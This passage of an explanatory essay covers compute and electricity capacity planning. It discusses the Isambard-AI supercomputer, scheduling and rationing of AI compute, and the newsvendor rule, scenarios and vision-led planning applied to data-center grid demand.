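In a May 2026 survey, 87 percent of Isambard-AI's users said they couldn't have done their work without it. This is close to a direct measure of induced demand, though it counts users rather than computing hours, and people who want to keep free access have a reason to say yes. Even if the true share were half that, much of the machine's use would exist only because the government built it and made access free. Enabling such use is the purpose of a research machine, but it means that full use doesn't show that the forecast behind the machine was right.

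Researchers also adapt when computing capacity is short. A team in London that built a model to detect eye disease shrank its images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, partly because it had too few chips. This demand has no natural limit, since the same project could use sixty times as much data if computing time were free.

After the committee has chosen projects, software decides when each job runs. Suppose a machine has 100 chips, a job is using 60 of them for the next five hours, and the next job in line needs 80. If jobs run strictly in order, 40 chips sit idle for five hours. With *backfilling*, the software lets a smaller job go first if it will finish within those five hours. Users therefore have to state how long their jobs will take, and most centers stop any job after a day or two.

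In 1999, NASA researchers James Jones and Bill Nitzberg reviewed a decade of such scheduling changes on their own machines. With simple ordering of jobs, the machines were 40 to 60 percent busy. Backfilling raised that by about 15 percentage points, and limiting the size of jobs raised it further. For a machine that had been 55 percent busy, backfilling added about as much usable capacity as buying a machine a quarter larger.

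Some centers also charge users in computing time instead of money. At NERSC, an American government center in California, a project receives a budget of hours, and priority jobs use up those hours at least twice as fast. This makes users consider how urgent a job is without favoring rich departments.

### How AI companies ration compute

AI companies have more freedom to use prices to manage demand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge half price for *batch* requests, which they can take up to 24 hours to answer. This lets them run the requests when their chips are less busy. In February 2025 DeepSeek cut prices by 50 to 75 percent for eight hours a day, mostly overnight in China. It ended the discount that September.

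DeepSeek also published its server use for one day just after the discount began. It used 278 servers at peak and 227 on average. Spreading the work evenly would have saved 51 servers, or 18 percent. But DeepSeek already switched servers to research and training at night, so the real saving would have been smaller. A company with little other work for its chips gains more from offering off-peak discounts.

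Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so companies limit their usage. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 and expected them to affect less than 5 percent of subscribers. In March 2026 it made allowances run out faster during busy weekday hours, and said that about 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. In May it announced a deal that gave it more than 220,000 chips at a SpaceX data center in Tennessee. At the same time, it dropped the peak-hour restriction on its coding tool and doubled the tool's five-hour allowance.

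Those subscribers could then use more at the same price, only because the company had more chips. Anthropic said how many people its limits would affect but not how much computing they had wanted, and AI companies have published little about how much discounts or limits change total use.

### The case for public supply

DSIT argues that the market provides too little computing for research. A single H100 chip can cost up to £36,000, and renting hundreds for months is beyond most university budgets. A companion report to London Economics' evaluation estimated that public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1, but this estimate depends heavily on how much of the work would have happened anyway.

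DSIT justifies public compute by citing the "under-provision of public goods". Published research is a public good because anyone can use it, but chips are not, because a chip that one team is using is unavailable to everyone else. The argument therefore justifies paying for researchers' computing, which a government can do by renting machines, as India does, instead of owning them.

National security is a better argument for ownership. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and a country with no computing of its own would have had few alternatives. But Isambard-AI runs on American chips, so Britain could keep using it after a dispute with the United States but might struggle to replace it.

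Long lead times are also a reason to act early, though more for sites and power lines than for chips. London Economics called Britain's speed in setting up its machines "remarkable" by the standards of public projects. The Bristol team has already secured ten times its present power supply for a successor machine.

### The case against

Chips age quickly. Isambard-AI ranked eleventh among the world's supercomputers in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. DSIT warned in 2025 that most of Britain's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Isambard-AI cost about $300 million, which works out to about $1.40 per chip-hour over five years at 90 percent use, before electricity and staff. Cloud companies charged $2 to $7 in 2025. At 25 percent use, about the level Reuters reported in China, each hour would cost about $5.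 Public ownership is therefore cheap only when the government has judged demand well.

An old chip can also gain value when computing is scarce. SemiAnalysis reported that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. A government that had bought early would have looked wise that spring, unlike one that had bought at the peak of the Chinese boom.

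Private companies also respond to demand on a far larger scale. Britain planned to spend up to £2 billion on public machines by 2030, less than a hundredth of the IEA's figure for five technology companies' capital spending in 2025 alone. In the medium forecast, the public sector accounts for only 0.2 GW of the 6.3 GW that Britain will need in 2030. A government can use public machines to decide which research happens, but not to close a national shortage. It has far more influence over the shortage through planning permission and the grid.

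## How much to build when demand is uncertain

Whoever orders a power line, a turbine or a public supercomputer has to decide how much capacity to buy before knowing how much people will use. Textbooks solve a simple version of this problem for a newsvendor, who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell, and the same rule can be used to choose how many gigawatts to build.

### The newsvendor's rule

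Suppose a region is building capacity for data centers. Each gigawatt that stands idle costs it $100 million a year, a little more than a peaking power station costs customers in its first year at 2024 prices. Each gigawatt of demand that it can't serve costs $300 million a year. (The shortage cost is invented.)

A planner who adds a little more capacity takes a gamble. If demand turns out higher than the plan, the extra capacity avoids a loss at the $300 million rate. If it doesn't, the extra capacity wastes money at the $100 million rate. The planner should keep adding until the two risks balance, which happens when

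chance that demand is no higher than capacity = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost).

Here the right-hand side is 300/400, or 75 percent. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 GW, there is a 75 percent chance that it is no higher than 7.5 GW, so the region should build 7.5 GW. The table shows the average yearly cost of shortage and surplus under three plans.

| Capacity built | Shortage costs $300 million per GW | Shortage costs $100 million per GW |
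|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | $500 million | $250 million |
| 7.5 GW | $375 million | $313 million |
| 10 GW | $500 million | $500 million |

If shortages cost $300 million, building for the average forecast of 5 GW is no better than building for the highest possible demand.

The last column assumes that curtailment makes a missing gigawatt cost no more than an idle one. The ratio is then one half, the region should build 5 GW, and its average cost falls by a third. In practice, the region should build somewhat more than 5 GW, because larger shortages require deeper cuts.

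### Projects that arrive whole

Data center demand changes in large steps, because each large project either opens at a particular place or doesn't. Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, modeled a simplified grid for the Mid-Atlantic states with seven possible data centers of 3 GW each. They compared strengthening power lines for every project, only for projects above some probability of opening, and for all possible combinations of projects weighted by their probability. Texas's Batch Zero resembles the second approach, since it counts a project in full or leaves it out.

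They averaged the results over 397 sets of probabilities and valued undelivered electricity at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, instead assumes that late projects wait for the lines to be built and that waiting costs nothing.

| Lines planned for | Built at first | Total if customers lose power | Total if late projects wait |
|---|---|---|---|
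| Every project | $43.6 million a year | $43.6 million | $43.6 million |
| All combinations, weighted | $26.4 million | $31.1 million | $27.8 million |
| Projects at least 50% likely | $16.5 million | $219.7 million | $20.2 million |
| Projects at least 80% likely | $7.6 million | $499.1 million | $15.5 million |

The weighted plan necessarily has the lowest cost in the third column, because the model chose it to minimize that cost. Dong and colleagues ran a more useful test by giving the planner wrong probabilities. The weighted plan's average cost rose only to $37.2 million, still below the cost of building for everyone.

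But a utility normally makes a data center wait for adequate lines rather than connecting it early and then cutting off its neighbors. If waiting cost nothing, the strictest screening would be cheapest. The true cost lies between the two columns, so the choice of plan depends heavily on what a delay costs and whom it hurts.

The model also assumes that each project succeeds or fails independently. Under that assumption, if seven projects each have an even chance of opening, the chance that all or none of them open is less than 2 percent. But data centers depend on the same AI market, so a boom or a slump could easily decide most of them together. Very high and very low totals are therefore probably more likely than the model predicts.

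### When building attracts demand

The newsvendor's rule takes demand as given, as predict and provide does. Suppose instead that each gigawatt built induces half a gigawatt of demand, the invented figure used earlier. Building the planned 7.5 GW then induces 3.75 GW of demand, which leaves 3.75 GW for external growth and raises the chance of a shortage from 25 percent to 62.5 percent. The region would have to build 15 GW to bring that chance back to 25 percent.

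Building 15 GW may still be sensible if the new customers pay all the costs they cause. They would then harm nobody, and their demand would make idle plants less likely. If they don't pay, the region can build 7.5 GW and charge newcomers more or connect them only if they accept curtailment. The rule can't determine which capacity to build, because it treats every unserved gigawatt as an equal loss, even when a data center could open elsewhere at little extra cost.

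Planning models usually leave this feedback out, but *Power Couple?* (2026) includes it. In its model, investment in clean power makes electricity effectively cheaper, and AI developers respond by using more computing. For AI, though, shorter waits probably induce more demand than cheaper power does.

### Whose costs count

People who agree on the forecast can still want very different amounts of capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, a gigawatt of chips earns more than $11 billion a year. Even if only a tenth of that is profit, an AI company that applied the rule to its own losses would want about 9.2 GW. Suppose households lose $20 million a year for each missing gigawatt, because a data center that doesn't open pays nothing toward the existing grid. If they also have to pay for idle capacity, they would want only 1.7 GW. A utility whose customers pay for everything it builds has no reason to stop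 before 10 GW.

Knowledge Problem's *You Can't Just Plug in a Data Center* points out that forecasts are easy to inflate when someone else bears the cost. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, fears that speculation will lead to an overbuild costing at least $100 billion and wants markets to put the risk on those who expect to benefit. A large-load tariff partly does this. Under one, the AI company would still ask for 9.2 GW, but it would pay for the roughly 4 GW that would stand idle on average.

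AI companies can't carry all of the risk of misjudging demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that too much computing capacity could set off market corrections and financial stress, which would hurt people who had no part in the decision. Too little would make AI services worse and less reliable.

Where private companies build the power stations, nobody applies the rule for the region as a whole. A company that owns several stations earns less from all of them when a new one lowers the price. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) shows that this can stop investment even while demand grows. PJM's auction in July 2026 attracted only about 525 MW of new capacity for 2028–29, although the demand forecast for that year had risen by roughly 2 GW. The cap on auction prices and the long wait for turbines may also explain much of that gap.

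In their model of Texas, the average wholesale price doubles in ten years, from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour, if nobody builds anything. The real increase would probably be larger, because the model assumes that ordinary customers want only a quarter as much electricity at $60 as at $30, and households don't respond nearly that strongly.

### Waiting and building in stages

Planners rarely have to order everything at once. Suppose a region's demand will be either 2 GW or 8 GW, with equal chances, and the region will find out which only when customers are ready to connect. If it builds 8 GW now, 6 GW may sit idle for, say, ten years, until other growth uses it. If each idle gigawatt costs $100 million a year, the expected waste is half of 6 GW × $100 million × 10 years, or $3 billion.

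If the region builds 2 GW now, it risks a 6 GW shortage that lasts until it can build the rest. At $300 million per gigawatt per year, the expected loss is $900 million for each year of waiting. Starting small is therefore cheaper if the region can add the other 6 GW in less than three years and four months. If curtailment reduces the cost of a shortage to $100 million per gigawatt per year, starting small is cheaper as long as the region can add the 6 GW in less than ten years.

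| What is being built | Usual time to build |
|---|---|
| Data center | 9 months to 2 years |
| Batteries | 1 to 2 years |
| Gas power station, including the wait for a turbine | 4 to 7 years |
| High-voltage line | 3 to more than 10 years |

An article from the University of Florida gives the shortest time for data centers, while *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 to 24 months. Crosier and colleagues report waits of five to seven years for new gas turbines.

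By this arithmetic the region should order lines early and leave batteries until later, although batteries can cover only a few hours at a time. It can also buy land and permits for a second power station, or put up towers with room for another set of wires, and decide later whether to use them. These steps cost little compared with the plant itself. Economists value them with *real options analysis*, which puts a monetary value on the ability to expand. But building in stages can be more expensive overall, since two small lines usually cost more than one large one.

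Waiting helps only if the planner learns something in the meantime. Data center construction starts are good evidence of demand, but they come too late for a planner who has to order turbines. Tariffs provide weaker evidence much sooner. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* (2026), report that after AEP Ohio and a sister utility in Indiana and Michigan introduced tariffs, their forecasts for 2030 fell by about a third and about half, respectively. They propose that regulators first approve enough power plants to meet proven need, then release later batches as customers sign contracts, pay deposits and start construction. Colorado already buys some of its power this way.

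### The case for building ahead

People who want to build ahead mostly argue that shortages cost more than planners assume. Ember argues that technology companies won't wait for a grid when another country has one ready. It reports that data centers and cloud computing bring in a fifth of foreign direct investment in the Netherlands, and that data centers added €10.4 billion to the German economy in 2024. Norway's grid operator is planning for data centers to triple their electricity use between 2022 and 2030.

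These totals don't show what a country loses by turning away one more data center, because the grid capacity, land and workers would have other uses. When a project moves from the Netherlands to Belgium, Europe as a whole loses little. The argument is stronger when a project would otherwise leave Europe, because Europe would then lose the investment.

American federal agencies stress reliability. In July 2025 the Department of Energy warned that the hours in which Americans risk losing power could rise a hundredfold by 2030. Its calculation assumed that 104 GW of older power stations would close, so keeping some of them open is an alternative to building new capacity for at least a few years.

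AI companies stress competition with China. In July 2025 Anthropic said that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. That October OpenAI urged the government to add 100 GW of generating capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. Most of the Chinese total was solar and wind, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than gas or nuclear plants. Both companies would also benefit from new capacity that others might have to pay for.

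E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024) argues more convincingly that new factories, electric cars and electric heating will add demand even if demand from data centers falls short. In the earlier example, if that growth filled the idle capacity in five years instead of ten, starting small would be cheaper only if the region could build the rest within 20 months. But a line to a remote data center can't serve electric cars in a distant city, so the argument works best for capacity that many kinds of customers could use.

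### The case for planning around uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues at RMI, an American nonprofit that promotes clean energy, modeled a typical Midwestern utility that builds for many data centers when only some arrive. If all customers share the cost, an average household pays $118 more a year for generation when the utility relies mainly on gas to serve the data centers, and $94 more when it picks the cheapest mix of gas, solar, batteries and flexible demand.

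The cheapest mix always included at least 4,341 MW of solar, 1,085 MW of flexible demand and 696 MW of gas by 2030, whether or not all the data centers came. A utility can commit to those amounts without knowing which forecast is right, and decide on most of the gas later.

However, Cohen and colleagues did not estimate the cost of building too little, the newsvendor's shortage cost, which their model can't represent well. They focused on overbuilding because it has historically been the more common mistake in American utility forecasts, though recent forecasts of data-center demand have erred in both directions. Because they measured only the surplus cost, their results are a much better guide to which plant to build first than to how much to build.

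Consumer advocates focus first on who pays for new capacity, as Ohio's did in opposing the technology companies' rival tariff. This focus doesn't require a smaller grid, because if data centers will use the capacity, they lose little by promising to pay for it.

### Scenarios after predict and provide

British transport planners have spent years trying to stop relying on a single forecast. Since 2022 the Department for Transport has published seven *common analytical scenarios*, each with its own assumptions about factors such as population, economic growth, technology and how people travel. Planners run a traffic model with and without a proposed road under each scenario, to find out in which ones the road would be worth its cost.

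Rohr and Batley (2026), in *The use of scenarios in transport modelling and appraisal*, accept predict and provide where planners can attach credible probabilities to different futures. Otherwise, they want plans that perform acceptably in many futures, even if they aren't ideal in any.

One test is *regret*, the gap between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost in hindsight. In the newsvendor example, the largest possible regret from building 7.5 GW is $750 million a year, compared with $1.5 billion for 5 GW and $1 billion for 10 GW. A planner who minimizes the largest possible regret therefore still chooses 7.5 GW, without using probabilities. Adding a scenario in which demand reaches 20 GW raises the answer to 15 GW, so the choice of scenarios influences the decision as much as a forecast would.

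The range of scenarios also has to be wide enough. The Department for Transport tells planners to set traffic growth in their high and low scenarios at least 50 percent above and below the central one. A 50 percent margin around the midpoints of the national forecasts of 1989, 1997, 2008 and 2015 would have given low scenarios of 56, 26, 16 and 10.5 percent growth by 2025. Actual growth was lower every time, at 44, 22, 11 and 9 percent.

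Rohr and Batley found no study showing that scenarios had changed a decision, and recommended that the Department for Transport find out whether its own scenarios had. The department's *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (2025) acknowledges that the seven scenarios don't work for everyone who has to use them. The department is replacing them with guidance that lets planners design scenarios to suit a project.

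### Starting from a chosen outcome

Other planners first choose the future they want, then work out how to reach it. They call this *decide and provide*, or *vision-led planning*. *Vision-led Transport Planning* (2026), by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, describes a process in which planners agree on an outcome, draw up several plausible futures, list possible measures, test each measure in every future, and combine those that work into a strategy. The forum still recommends forecasting for short-term projects with well-understood demand.

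Greater Manchester's transport strategy, first published in 2017, is a leading example of vision-led planning. Its target is for half of all journeys to be on foot, by bicycle or on public transport by 2040, up from 39 percent, and planners choose investments to meet that target. England's national planning policy now also defines a vision-led approach, in contrast to predict and provide.

Transport planning practice has changed less than the documents. According to the International Transport Forum, conventional forecasting still dominates in most countries and often goes unquestioned. Paddeu, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Practitioner views on transport planning's evolution*, interviewed 23 British practitioners, who blamed the limited change on a lack of political will, public resistance and the official appraisal process. TransportXtra's *Vision-led transport planning is gathering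 momentum* describes developers who still commission traditional traffic models in case they have to appeal a refusal, and highway authorities that go back to worrying about road capacity because others judge them on it. These are mostly insiders' opinions, and nobody seems to have counted how many decisions the newer approach has changed.

Choosing an outcome can be as biased as forecasting. TransportXtra's *New visions for old issues means paradigm shift for transport planning* raises the question of who defines the vision, which matters a great deal when a developer helps to write it. A vision need not favor less traffic. The forum's own examples include Denmark's "Great H", a vision of a motorway network. The EU's goal of tripling its data-center capacity, which it set before the supporting analysis, is also a chosen outcome.

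The forum replies, fairly, that forecasts also contain judgments about what matters, hidden in their assumptions, and that stating those judgments openly lets people argue about them. But low demand can show that a forecast of 8 GW was wrong, while a government can keep 8 GW as its goal however few customers appear.

To guard against this, the forum recommends that planners set "tipping points" in advance, which are signs that they should replace a measure that no longer works. For example, a grid regulator could decide today to approve a second power line once customers have put down deposits on 3 GW, and to cancel it if they haven't done so within two years.
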